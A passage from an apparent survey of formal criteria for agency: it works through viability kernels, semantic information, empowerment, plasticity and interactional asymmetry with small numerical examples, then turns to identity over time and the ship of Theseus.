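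The choice of period can change the result. A dormant bacterial spore has almost no metabolism, so over a month it persists much as a rock does, and a researcher who tested it only during that time would find no closure. Over several years, the same bacterium might germinate and then build and repair itself.

### The viability kernel

A system can have the right organisation and still be about to die. We can find out whether it can keep going from its present state by calculating its *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some available course of action keeps the system within safe limits indefinitely. The concept comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed.

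Suppose that a simple creature has an energy store that holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. It is safe with 1 unit or more and dies at 0. At each step it does one of two things:

- **FEED** is possible only with at least 2 units in the store, because finding food takes effort. It leaves the store 1 unit fuller, up to the maximum of 3.
- **REST** is always possible and lowers the store by 1 unit.

We start with all the safe states, {1, 2, 3}, and delete any state from which every available action leads outside the set. We then repeat this with the smaller set until there is nothing left to delete.

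| Round | State | FEED leads to | REST leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not available | 0 | Delete |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Keep |

The second round deletes nothing, so the kernel is {2, 3}. A creature with 1 unit is alive, but it doesn't have enough energy to look for food and can only rest until it dies. Someone who checked only whether the creature was alive would see no difference between 1 unit and 2.

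Tsiokos, who uses viability kernels to test for agents in a small simulated world, writes one round of deletion as an operation on a set of states K:

V(K) = {s in K : s is safe, and some affordable action from s leads only to states in K}.

The kernel is the largest set that this operation leaves unchanged. "Largest" is necessary because the operation also leaves the empty set unchanged. If the number of states is finite, the calculation always ends, because every round before the last removes at least one state.

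The kernel alone doesn't show that a system maintains itself. A rock that can do nothing and is in no danger has a kernel containing all its states. To test whether a system's activity matters, we can remove an action and recalculate the kernel. Without FEED, the creature loses state 1 in the first round, state 2 in the second and state 3 in the third, so its kernel is empty. The rock's kernel stays the same whatever we remove. Being in the kernel also shows only that a safe course of action exists. A creature that starts with a full store will still die in three steps if it always rests.

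A larger problem is chance. Tsiokos counts an action as safe only if every possible result stays within the set, however improbable some of them are. Suppose that FEED fails one time in ten and that a failure costs 1 unit. From state 2, a failure leads to state 1, so we now have to delete 2. From state 3, a failure leads to 2, so we have to delete 3 as well. The kernel is empty, but the creature may still live for a long time. Write T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the average number of steps until death from each state, if it feeds whenever it can. Then

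T₁ = 1

T₂ = 1 + 0.9T₃ + 0.1T₁

T₃ = 1 + 0.9T₃ + 0.1T₂.

The solution is T₂ = 101 and T₃ = 111. If FEED failed only one time in a hundred, a creature with a full store would live for about 10,100 steps on average, and its kernel would still be empty.

Every real organism has some chance of dying whatever it does, so on this strict version its kernel is probably empty. To apply the idea to living things, researchers have to set a time limit and an acceptable risk, or use a measure of degree, such as average lifetime.

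### Scrambling information

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose measuring how much a system's survival depends on information, by how much worse it would survive without the correlations between its internal state and its environment. A bacterium, for example, stays alive partly because its internal state reflects where the food is.

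They begin with many examples of a system, each in its own surroundings, and a *viability function* V, which is a number representing how far the system still exists at a given time. Then they randomly reassign the systems to different surroundings. In symbols, if x is the state of the system and y the state of its surroundings, they replace the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). The same systems and surroundings are still there, but they no longer match. After a period τ, they compare the two cases:

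value of information = V(unscrambled) − V(scrambled).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this to three examples:

- **Rocks in fields, over a year.** Moving rocks from one field to another makes almost no difference to how many crumble into dust. The information has very little value.
- **Hurricanes over the summer Caribbean, over an hour.** Hurricanes need a constant flow of energy, unlike rocks, but a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air does about as well as before. The value is low again.
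- **Birds that store food in a forest, over a year.** A bird placed in a random part of the forest can't find its stores and is more likely to die. The value is high.

The measure therefore separates the bird from the hurricane, unlike the simple definition of self-maintenance. But the result for hurricanes depends on which surroundings we include. Kolchinsky and Wolpert move hurricanes only between places with warm water. If we also included winter storms over cold seas, the scrambling would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would soon weaken, and the value of information would rise. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measures depend on this choice and suggest that scientists could make it more objective by looking for the starting distribution with the highest value of information, but this might make hurricanes look more like birds.

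A system usually has some information that doesn't help it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 useful bit about which of two places contains food, along with 1,000 bits about other things. They scramble as much of this information as possible without changing the system's viability. They call what remains *semantic information*, meaning information that matters to the system's continued existence. In this example, the semantic information is the 1 bit about food.

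They also calculate it for a simulated creature in a row of five locations. The creature starts in the middle, at location 3, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. It knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one location of itself, so it makes no difference whether the food is at 2, 3 or 4. All that matters is whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere in between, and these have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The semantic information is the entropy of that distribution:

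−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) = 1.37 bits.

About 60 per cent of the creature's information therefore matters to its survival over the five time steps of the simulation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that this measure could also define autonomous agency. A system with more semantic information would then be more of an agent. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes a related distinction between information that is merely present, information that a causal mechanism can transmit, and information whose use contributes to some function.

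One difficulty with using this as a test of self-maintenance is that the scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, so a system counts as more viable when its probability is concentrated on fewer states. This is reasonable because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms produce a living one. But they note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep a high viability by this measure while turning into something else.

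The other difficulty is that a system may maintain itself without needing much information about its surroundings. A cell in a uniform broth still builds its membrane and repairs its enzymes. It would do just as well if we moved it to another flask of the same broth, so the value of its information would be close to zero, as it was for the hurricane. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest also measuring the information that parts of a system have about one another, which might distinguish the cell from the hurricane, but they leave this for later work. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, defines semantic information without giving viability a primary role. That makes the concept easier to apply to technology but removes its connection with self-maintenance.

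### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a more realistic simulation. A forager moves at constant speed across a square field, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. Pieces of food appear at random places and decay after a while. The forager detects food up to 4 units away and collects anything within 1 unit. When it detects a piece, it turns towards it and travels in a straight line until it has collected some food.

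Sowinski and colleagues made the sensor less accurate by adding a random error to the direction of each turn. The error could be up to 180η degrees on either side, where η is a number between 0 and 1. The forager gets log₂(1/η) bits of information from each detection, which is 2 bits when η is 0.25 and none when η is 1, where it turns in a completely random direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 values of η and used average lifetime as the viability function.

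Small errors hardly mattered. Average lifetime stayed almost level until the error reached a certain size and then fell steeply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the *semantic threshold*, and its location follows from simple geometry. If food is at the edge of the forager's range, 4 units away, the forager will still pass within 1 unit of it as long as its direction is wrong by no more than 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. This corresponds to an η of 14.5/180, or about 0.08, and to

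log₂(1/0.08) ≈ 3.64 bits.

With more information than this, the forager always reaches the food it has detected, and extra accuracy only shortens its path slightly. With less, it sometimes misses the food. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two distances, not on the forager's speed or fuel consumption, and it was the same for three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

The effect on survival was large. Simulations with an accurate sensor lasted about 750 time steps on average, which is 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel. For a forager that turns at random, Sowinski and colleagues derive the formula

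average lifetime = (starting fuel ÷ rate of fuel use) ÷ (1 − v/v*),

where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would run into enough food by accident to live indefinitely. In their main simulations the forager started with half a tank, v was 20 and v* was 50. Its average lifetime was therefore 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83 of the time that a full tank lasts.

The formula also shows how much the value of information depends on the environment. If food is plentiful enough, v* falls to the forager's own speed, and even a forager with a useless sensor survives. It still has to move and eat to keep itself going, but information about the food's location makes little difference.

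Sowinski and colleagues suggest that semantic thresholds might help explain how agents arise, since hurricanes and cells both depend on a flow of energy but only cells are considered agents. Their simulation doesn't yet provide much evidence for this. They describe viability as defined from within the system, but the programmers decided that an empty tank means death, and the forager never builds or repairs any part of itself. They have, however, shown that someone can calculate semantic information for a fairly complicated creature and explain the result. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible physical tests, including a flow reactor experiment and the use of synthetic cells.

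### Is self-maintenance enough for agency?

If any contribution to one's own existence counts as self-maintenance, flames and storms maintain themselves, yet hardly anyone thinks they act. López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that persistence and a tendency to return to a stable state are too permissive to be sufficient for agency. One response is to keep the weak criterion but also require choice capacity, which excludes flames because they have no alternative ways of burning to choose between. Another is to require organisational closure, which excludes flames and most storms but probably not everything we want to exclude. A forest may have closure, since its trees, fungi and soil help to maintain one another, but it is not obvious that the forest as a whole acts.

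López-Díaz and Gershenson treat closure as the threshold for autonomy, but they require an agent to also use its own internal organisation to adjust its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe a bacterium that seems to do this. When *E. coli* becomes warmer, it suppresses genes used for respiration before the oxygen runs out. This helps because rising temperature and falling oxygen usually go together in its environment. If that relationship is reversed, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response, so physics alone doesn't determine the link between warmth and respiration.

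The higher threshold would exclude a protocell that only reacts to present conditions. Barandiaran would count one as a minimal agent if its membrane regulates what goes in and out in a way that keeps it alive. Horibe and Suzuki describe a spectrum with no single threshold, from systems that merely form patterns to systems that guide their own maintenance. These researchers mostly agree about how the protocell, the bacterium and the flame work, but more experiments on protocells wouldn't settle their disagreement about how much of this organisation something needs before we should call it an agent.

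Self-maintenance also applies to systems, not to particular movements. A person with Parkinson's disease maintains herself, but this doesn't make her tremor an action. Requiring that an action itself contribute to self-maintenance would exclude the tremor but not shivering, which keeps people warm. Most of us wouldn't call shivering an action in the sense that putting on a coat is one.

### Is self-maintenance necessary for agency?

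If a guided missile or a chess program is an agent, self-maintenance is not necessary for agency. The missile follows its target and corrects its course, but destroys itself if it succeeds. The program compares moves and chooses good ones, but does nothing to keep its computer running. Russell and Norvig define an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include the missile and arguably the program.

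Defenders of the criterion usually reply that these machines are not agents in their own right. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that an ordinary machine gets its function from its designer or user, while the parts of an organism have functions because they help maintain it. Barandiaran adds that robots depend on people for their design and continued existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson would accept a synthetic, non-living agent if it had comparable closure, standards of viability and anticipation, so this reply does not simply favour living things.

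A newborn baby would soon die without other people, so dependence on others can't be the whole explanation. But the baby's body turns milk into new cells and repairs its own tissues, while the missile makes none of its parts. Viruses are in between. López-Díaz and Gershenson say a virus by itself is not autonomous, because it can't regenerate everything it needs to continue, but that it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host.

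The objector already agreed that the missile doesn't maintain itself, and this reply only gives the reason. Defenders still have to explain why something that doesn't maintain itself can't act. They mainly argue that only a self-maintaining system has anything at stake, so only its activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Someone who cares mainly about what a system can do to the world has little reason to accept this, since the missile will hit the ship whether or not it has anything at stake.

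Defenders could instead argue that the chess program does maintain itself, because playing well leads people to keep and copy it. But a reliable doorbell would count as maintaining itself for the same reason, so this argument makes the criterion much too weak.

Animals that die for their young are a different kind of counterexample, because nobody wants to exclude them. A female octopus that starves while guarding her eggs is clearly doing something, but her guarding would not be an action if every action had to promote the individual's survival. She meets the self-maintenance condition if it requires only that the system maintain itself, because her heart still beats, her gills still take in oxygen, and her cells still replace their worn-out parts. Much like the creature with 1 unit of energy, she has left the viability kernel but still has organisational closure. This is a good reason not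 to make membership of the kernel a requirement for agency. Leaving it out also allows people who go on hunger strike or give their lives for a cause to count as agents.

Some would say that the octopus maintains her lineage rather than her body. This explains why such behaviour evolved, but it means that the lineage, rather than the octopus, meets the criterion, so we still need a reason to call the individual octopus an agent. The lineage view also doesn't explain the case of a person who dies to save a stranger.

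A third possibility is that habits can maintain themselves. Barandiaran accepts a form of goal-directedness based on patterns of perception and movement as well as one based on metabolism. A smoking habit, for example, could keep itself going while harming the body, since each cigarette strengthens the urge to have another. On this approach, a robot that never repaired its body could maintain itself in another sense, if it had learned patterns of behaviour that depended on being repeated. But a rut in a dirt road also keeps itself going by repetition, and it is clearly not an agent. Cars tend to follow the rut and deepen it, which makes the next car more likely to follow it. To exclude the rut, we would probably have to require closure again, this time among a set of habits that support one another.

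These replies all change what the system is supposed to maintain. If we can choose a body, a habit, a family or a species after seeing what a system does, almost any system could pass the test. The missile could count as maintaining the country that launched it. Researchers therefore need to decide what they are testing, and over what period, before they look at the result, as López-Díaz and Gershenson require in the first step of their procedure.

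## Choice capacity

A flame maintains itself, but it can burn in only one way at any moment, so a definition of agency that also requires choice would exclude it. Here, a system has a choice if at least two courses of action are open to it that would lead to measurably different futures. Tsiokos gives the example of throwing a stone, which leaves the world different from how it would otherwise have been.

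Choice capacity doesn't require free will or a conscious decision. The possible courses of action can be directions of swimming or patterns of current in a wire, and earlier events may determine which one the system takes. But two courses with the same result do not amount to a choice. For example, if a lift has two buttons for the ground floor, the passenger ends up in the same place whichever one is pressed.

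### Empowerment

The standard measure of choice capacity is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity from a system's actions to some later state:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

- **A** is the action, or a sequence of actions.
- **S** is the state that follows, such as the system's position or the colour of a lamp.
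- **p(a)** is the probability of trying each action.
- **I(A; S)** is the mutual information between the action and the later state, in bits.
- **max** means that we use whichever probabilities make the mutual information as large as possible.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that empowerment is calculated as if whatever controls the actions were free to take any of them. The probabilities p(a) therefore don't depend on the system's habits, and the result measures how much the system could affect the world, whatever it actually does. If two neighbours own identical cars, and one drives every day while the other never drives, their cars give them the same empowerment.

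| What the actions do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four actions have four different outcomes | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Four actions, but two of them have the same outcome | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Two actions, each of which produces the other's outcome 10% of the time | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |
| There is only one action | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes. In the second row, trying all four actions equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the shared outcome would come up half the time. To reach 1.58 bits, the three outcomes must be equally likely, which we can achieve by trying each of the two duplicate actions one time in six and each of the other two one time in three.

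In the third row, someone who knows the action still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. An error rate of 10% removes almost half the empowerment because nobody can tell from the outcome whether an error occurred. If a failed action left the lamp dark, so that the failure was obvious, the empowerment would be 0.9 bits.

For less symmetrical systems, researchers usually find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving all actions equal probability and scores each by how much its outcomes differ from the overall mixture. It then raises the probability of actions with high scores, lowers the others and repeats. In the faulty box from earlier, button A always gives green and button B gives red half the time. The first scores are 0.415 bits for A and 0.208 for B, so the algorithm raises the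 probability of A from 0.5 to 0.536. That probability eventually settles at 0.6, where both buttons score 0.322 bits, which is the capacity of the box.

### What counts as a different future

Salge and colleagues measure the later state through the system's own sensors, so their version depends on what the system can detect as well as what it can change. They describe a simulated creature on a grid with a box in the middle. If the creature can push and see the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the creature can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can bring about just as many states of the world.

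For a definition of agency, it seems better to measure the state of the world than what the agent observes of it. A person who posts a letter makes a difference even if she never finds out what happened. Tsiokos accordingly measures a state outside the system. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call the two versions "observation empowerment" and "state empowerment", and want researchers to specify which one they report.

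Measured empowerment also depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. Suppose a robot can point its arm anywhere within a right angle. If we distinguish directions 1 degree apart, it has about 90 outcomes and 6.5 bits of empowerment. If we distinguish directions a tenth of a degree apart, it has about 900 outcomes and 9.8 bits, although the robot hasn't changed. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require the same resolution for any two systems we compare.

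What a system knows about its situation can also affect its empowerment. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on when it is up, but on a random half of days somebody reverses the wiring. On any particular day, the switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If we average the two kinds of day before calculating, up and down each light the lamp half the time, so the empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues call the 1-bit figure state-dependent empowerment. A person who doesn't know the wiring can count on only the 0-bit figure because, although she can certainly change the lamp, she can't light it on purpose at the first attempt.

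### Horizons and budgets

Some actions make a difference only later, so we also have to choose a horizon, the number of steps before we look at the result. Suppose a door is locked with the key in it, and a robot can TURN the key or PUSH the door. After one step the door is shut whatever the robot did, so the robot's empowerment over the door is 0 bits. After two steps, TURN followed by PUSH has opened the door and the other three sequences have not, so the robot's empowerment is 1 bit. Tsiokos finds a similar effect in two versions of a simulated world. Their empowerment is equal at one step but differs from two steps onwards, because the order of moves matters much more in one version.

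Klyubin and colleagues' original example was a maze of 10 × 10 squares where a creature could move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but many end on the same square. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed places, where the creature could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it could reach about 46.

Empowerment can fail to distinguish between positions if the horizon is too long or too short. With 100 steps, the creature could reach every square from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. With one step, a creature in a tiny cell can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. An empowerment figure therefore means little unless we also know the horizon.

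A system may lack the resources to do everything its body allows. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one. Tsiokos accounts for resource limits by counting only sequences of actions that require no more resources in total than the system has at the start.

For example, suppose a creature on a long line has three steps, and moving left or right uses 1 unit of energy while staying put uses none.

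| Initial energy | Possible final positions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| 2 units | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 0 units | 1 | 0 bits |

This rule is easy to apply, but Tsiokos acknowledges that it can give the wrong answer when a system refuels along the way. A hungry animal may start without enough energy for a long journey but be able to eat as it goes.

Takahashi and Hayashi instead limit average energy use and calculate the highest empowerment for each limit. Suppose a robot can kick a ball, which uses 1 joule, or wait, which uses none. With an average limit of half a joule, it can kick half the time, which gives the full 1 bit. With a limit of a tenth of a joule, it can kick only one time in ten, which gives 0.47 bits. Bits per joule would be a misleading summary, because that ratio rises from 2 to 4.7 as the limit shrinks and keeps rising indefinitely. Takahashi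 and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of empowerment against energy.

### Fixed sequences and reactions

The calculations so far assume that the system chooses a sequence of actions beforehand and carries it out regardless of what happens. Researchers call this *open-loop* empowerment. *Closed-loop* empowerment lets each action depend on what has happened up to that point. Most researchers have used the open-loop version because it is simpler, and Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ only slightly in most situations.

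The difference can be large, however. Suppose a lamp has two pairs of buttons. In each pair, one button turns the lamp green and the other turns it red, but a coin toss decides which pair works. Pressing a button in the other pair lights the lamp green or red at random. Someone who sees the coin before pressing can always produce the colour she wants, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who must choose a button before the toss gets the colour she wants only three times in four, which gives her 0.19 bits. Even if we also record how the coin landed, so that we can tell which of her presses worked, she has only 0.5 bits.

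Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use the closed-loop version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which compares ways of measuring the power that people retain when AI systems assist them. They define it over T steps as

max over all policies of the sum, from t = 1 to T, of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

A policy here is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. At each step, we measure how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the new state, given the earlier states. The sum over all steps is called *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990.

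Ordinary mutual information would be the wrong measure here because reacting to something also creates a correlation with it. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random each second, with equal probability, and a person presses the button matching the colour she has just seen. Over two seconds, her second press always matches the lamp's first colour, so the two records have 1 bit of mutual information. But her presses don't affect the lamp, so the directed information from her presses to the lamp is 0, while the directed information from the lamp to her presses is 1 bit.

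Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a system that can react to what it observes can also ignore it and follow a fixed sequence of actions. The two are equal if the world is deterministic, the starting state is known, and both measures count the same outcomes, because observing then reveals nothing new.

Closed-loop empowerment suits a definition of agency better, because animals constantly correct what they are doing. It also fits the viability kernel better, because there too a system can choose its action according to its current state. Tsiokos combines the kernel with open-loop empowerment and notes the mismatch.

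### Whose choice is it?

Empowerment can be calculated for any variable labeled "action", whether or not the system controls it. Tsiokos uses the single-action system and the outside schedule mentioned earlier to detect mistakes in this labeling. The single-action system keeps changing state, as a planet does, but its empowerment is always 0 bits.

Behaviour that follows an outside schedule can look like a choice. A cork in a harbour, for example, drifts in with one tide and out with the next. The tides set its direction, so the cork is not choosing. This would still be true if the cork contained a small part that could be in position X or Y but had no effect on where the cork drifted.

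| Model | One "action" | The other "action" | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rising tide | X: cork drifts in | Y: cork drifts in | 0 bits |
| Correct, falling tide | X: cork drifts out | Y: cork drifts out | 0 bits |
| Incorrect, tide labelled as the cork's action | Rising: cork drifts in | Falling: cork drifts out | 1 bit |

Tsiokos wrote the simulation and so knows which model is correct. With a real cork, a researcher would have to intervene to find out, for example by moving the part from X to Y while the tide is rising.

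When several systems affect the same outcome, one system's empowerment can depend on what the others do. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a switch, and a lamp is green if the switches match and red if they don't. Ann has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if Bob leaves his switch alone, but none if he keeps flipping it at random where she can't see it. If both flip their switches at random, unseen by the other, neither has any empowerment alone, although together they control the lamp completely.

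*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the actions of other agents as noise. In its simulations, two mechanically linked agents each tried to maximise their own empowerment. When one was stronger, it came to dominate the other, whereas agents of similar strength cooperated. How much choice a system has can therefore depend on what its neighbours do.

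### The diver and the faller

Barandiaran and colleagues use a condition they call *interactional asymmetry* to address whose doing something is. They compare someone diving into the ocean with someone falling off a cliff. In mid-air, gravity, wind and air friction largely determine how both bodies move. The physical difference between the two events lasts only a split second, so a statistical test of what influences what would probably miss it unless researchers could record many nearly identical dives and falls.

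Their solution is to look at who changes the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, we can write their equations as

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during a limited time T, where p is part of Q.

In the first two equations, the system and the environment affect each other symmetrically. Q stands for the conditions under which they do so, such as whether there is solid ground under someone's feet. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, for a while, the system's own state changes some of these conditions.

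The diver's leg muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely. The same movements further from the edge would only have carried her a short way forward, so what she does also depends on the rest of Q. If wind blows someone off the cliff, the environment changes the conditions instead.

The gliding bird also meets the condition because it sets the angle of its wings, which determines how the wind pushes it, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. A kitten does not meet the condition while its mother is warming it, because she controls the interaction. A cell also does not meet it while water passes through its membrane by passive osmosis.

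Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that "systematically and repeatedly modulates" its coupling with the environment. The system doesn't have to do this all the time, and the environment can occasionally change the conditions by accident.

Empowerment gives the same result for the bird, which can reach different places by holding its wings differently. Unlike interactional asymmetry, though, empowerment measures the options available in a situation, not how a particular event came about, so it can't distinguish the diver from the faller. Just before they leave the cliff, both may be able to jump, stay or step back, and so have the same empowerment. Once in the air, both have very little control over where they land.

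A system can have interactional asymmetry without having options. Pressure builds up in a geyser until it erupts, which repeatedly changes how the geyser interacts with its surroundings, but the geyser can't do anything else. This suggests that a definition of agency should require both asymmetry and options.

Some movements that most people would not call actions still satisfy all the equations together. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks because of a change inside the patient, so the third equation seems to hold. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the agent as a whole must drive the interaction, rather than some local mechanism, but the equations do not represent this requirement. They also accept that a Parkinson's tremor meets the condition, and exclude it by separately requiring that actions follow the system's own norms.

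### Options that the system can never take

Empowerment may count options that a system has no way of taking. A robot arm with eight possible positions has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, even if its controller can only send it to one of them. The arm is like a person whose obsession prevents them from trying to do anything else.

Takahashi and Hayashi accept this result because they want to measure what a body can do, whatever controls it. To judge whether the whole robot is an agent, we can restrict the maximum to actions its controller can produce. Abel and colleagues allow such restrictions, which can reflect a system's body, memory or computing power. The robot then has 1 bit of empowerment if its controller can select two positions, and none if it can select only one.

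Deciding how far to restrict the options is harder. If we fix every detail inside a deterministic robot, only one action is possible, so every deterministic system would have zero empowerment. The information that a system actually transmits through its actions isn't a good substitute, because it can also be zero for someone who is clearly acting, such as a person who walks straight to the kitchen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that someone who pursues a single known goal by a deterministic policy generates no directed information, because chance plays no part in which action she takes.

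Their calculations suggest a solution, which is to let the goal vary. If a person would walk to a different room for each of four goals, her behaviour can transmit 2 bits. More generally, we could keep a system's construction fixed and vary its goals, memories and perceptions. This is reasonable, but we would have to decide which internal details belong to the construction, much as defenders of agent-level alternatives have to decide which details to leave out.

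### Random switches

Suppose a device contains a radioactive atom, a detector and a lamp. A switch turns the lamp green if the detector registers a decay within a second, and red if it doesn't. Few people would say that this device acts, but the switch controls the lamp, so an intervention on the switch would confirm 1 bit of empowerment. The randomness of the decay doesn't rule this out, because we calculate empowerment by trying actions at random.

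The best reply is that an agent must also respond to what happens to it. Abel and colleagues measure this by *plasticity*, which is the same calculation in the opposite direction:

plasticity = max over environments of the directed information from observations to actions.

The radioactive switch does not respond to its surroundings, so its plasticity is zero in every environment. Plasticity is also zero for a system that always does the same thing or only follows a clock. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero.

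A thermostat would probably pass this test, since the temperature affects its switch and the switch affects the temperature. More seriously, the test doesn't identify which side of an interaction is the agent. Abel and colleagues prove that a system's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob is the same as Bob's responsiveness to Alice. So whenever a system passes the test, its environment passes too. By this test, if a mouse is an agent, the rest of its cage is also an agent. Interactional asymmetry helps because it separates the two sides.

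Abel and colleagues also show that more empowerment can mean less plasticity. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever in the first room does nothing, the lever in the last controls the light completely, and those in between work some of the time. In the last room the mouse has the most control, but it learns nothing new from the light, because the light only reflects what the mouse has just done. No system can have both maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same period. So a system with more empowerment isn't necessarily more of an agent.

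### Power without aims

A system can have high empowerment that is useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot assistant can either help her with her goals or give her a board with seven switches unrelated to them.

With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step. This gives 8 options per step, 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't achieve any of her goals. With the robot's help, she can achieve any one of them at any of the three steps, or achieve none. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would give her the board.

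This is a strong objection to using empowerment as a measure of how powerful or well off someone is, but a weaker one to requiring some choice capacity for agency. The person with the board can still make a difference by doing one thing rather than another, and the criterion doesn't require the difference to be worth making. Someone who thinks that an agent must have aims will want to add that condition, but choice capacity would still be necessary, because a person who has aims but can't affect anything doesn't act on the world.

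### Finding actions without assuming them

The remaining objection is that the modeller has to decide what counts as an action before calculating anything. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers often assume a causal model without much justification, and try to discover agents from experimental data instead. They define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

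We could apply this test to the lamp with two buttons by swapping the wires. A person who wants green light will soon start pressing the other button. The radioactive switch will carry on as before, and so will the tide if we move the harbour wall. A thermostat will also fail, because if we rewire it to turn the heater on when the room is too warm, it will keep making the room hotter. The test is demanding, because it would also exclude an animal whose behaviour is entirely innate, at least if we watch only that animal and not the evolution of its species.

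In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) start without an action variable. They consider systems such as cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The rules account for everything that happens, so it is not obvious how a pattern of cells could act. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) solves this by comparing the pattern with others that could have been there instead. Roughly, a pattern performs an action if another pattern could have occupied the same surroundings and continued differently. The surroundings alone then don't determine what the pattern does next, which Biehl and Polani call non-heteronomy.

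This replaces an assumed list of actions with a comparison anyone can make from the rules. But the comparison is very permissive on its own, since two stones of different shapes will roll down the same slope in different ways. It also requires us to say beforehand which patterns count as entities, which Biehl and Polani leave largely open. If we count the two stones as possible versions of one entity, its shape will look like a choice. To avoid this, we need a way to tell whether the same thing has acted differently or another thing has replaced it.

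## Identity stability

A system has identity stability if it remains the same individual over time, by a stated test. Choice capacity already relies on this, because the same individual must be able to take more than one option. If one robot can only turn left and another can only turn right, neither has a choice.

In *Beyond Experience*, Swartz (2001) separates individuation, which is what distinguishes a thing from everything else at a given moment, from identity through time, which is what makes a later thing the same as an earlier one. A photograph can show that there is one cat on a mat, but not whether it is the cat that sat there yesterday.

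We can usually tell apart two things that look exactly alike by their location. John Locke argued in *Of Identity and Diversity* that a thing we see at a certain place and time cannot be another thing that exists elsewhere at the same time, however similar the two may be. But things move, so we can't tell from the present locations of two identical coins which one was on the left yesterday. Location also doesn't determine where a thing ends, which is hard to decide for anything without a sharp edge.

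### The ship of Theseus

*The Ship of Theseus* reproduces a passage in which Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed. Philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone kept the old planks and put them back together in their original order. We could easily tell the two resulting ships apart, because they would be in different places, but it is unclear which of them is the ship that Theseus sailed.

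Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy*, considered three answers:

- **The ship with the same matter.** This would be the reassembled ship. But a human body constantly replaces its matter, so by this standard the man who commits a crime is not the man who is later punished for it.
- **The ship with the same form.** Both ships have the original form, so two ships in different places would have to be one ship.
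- **The ship with all the same properties.** By this standard, a man who stands up becomes someone else.

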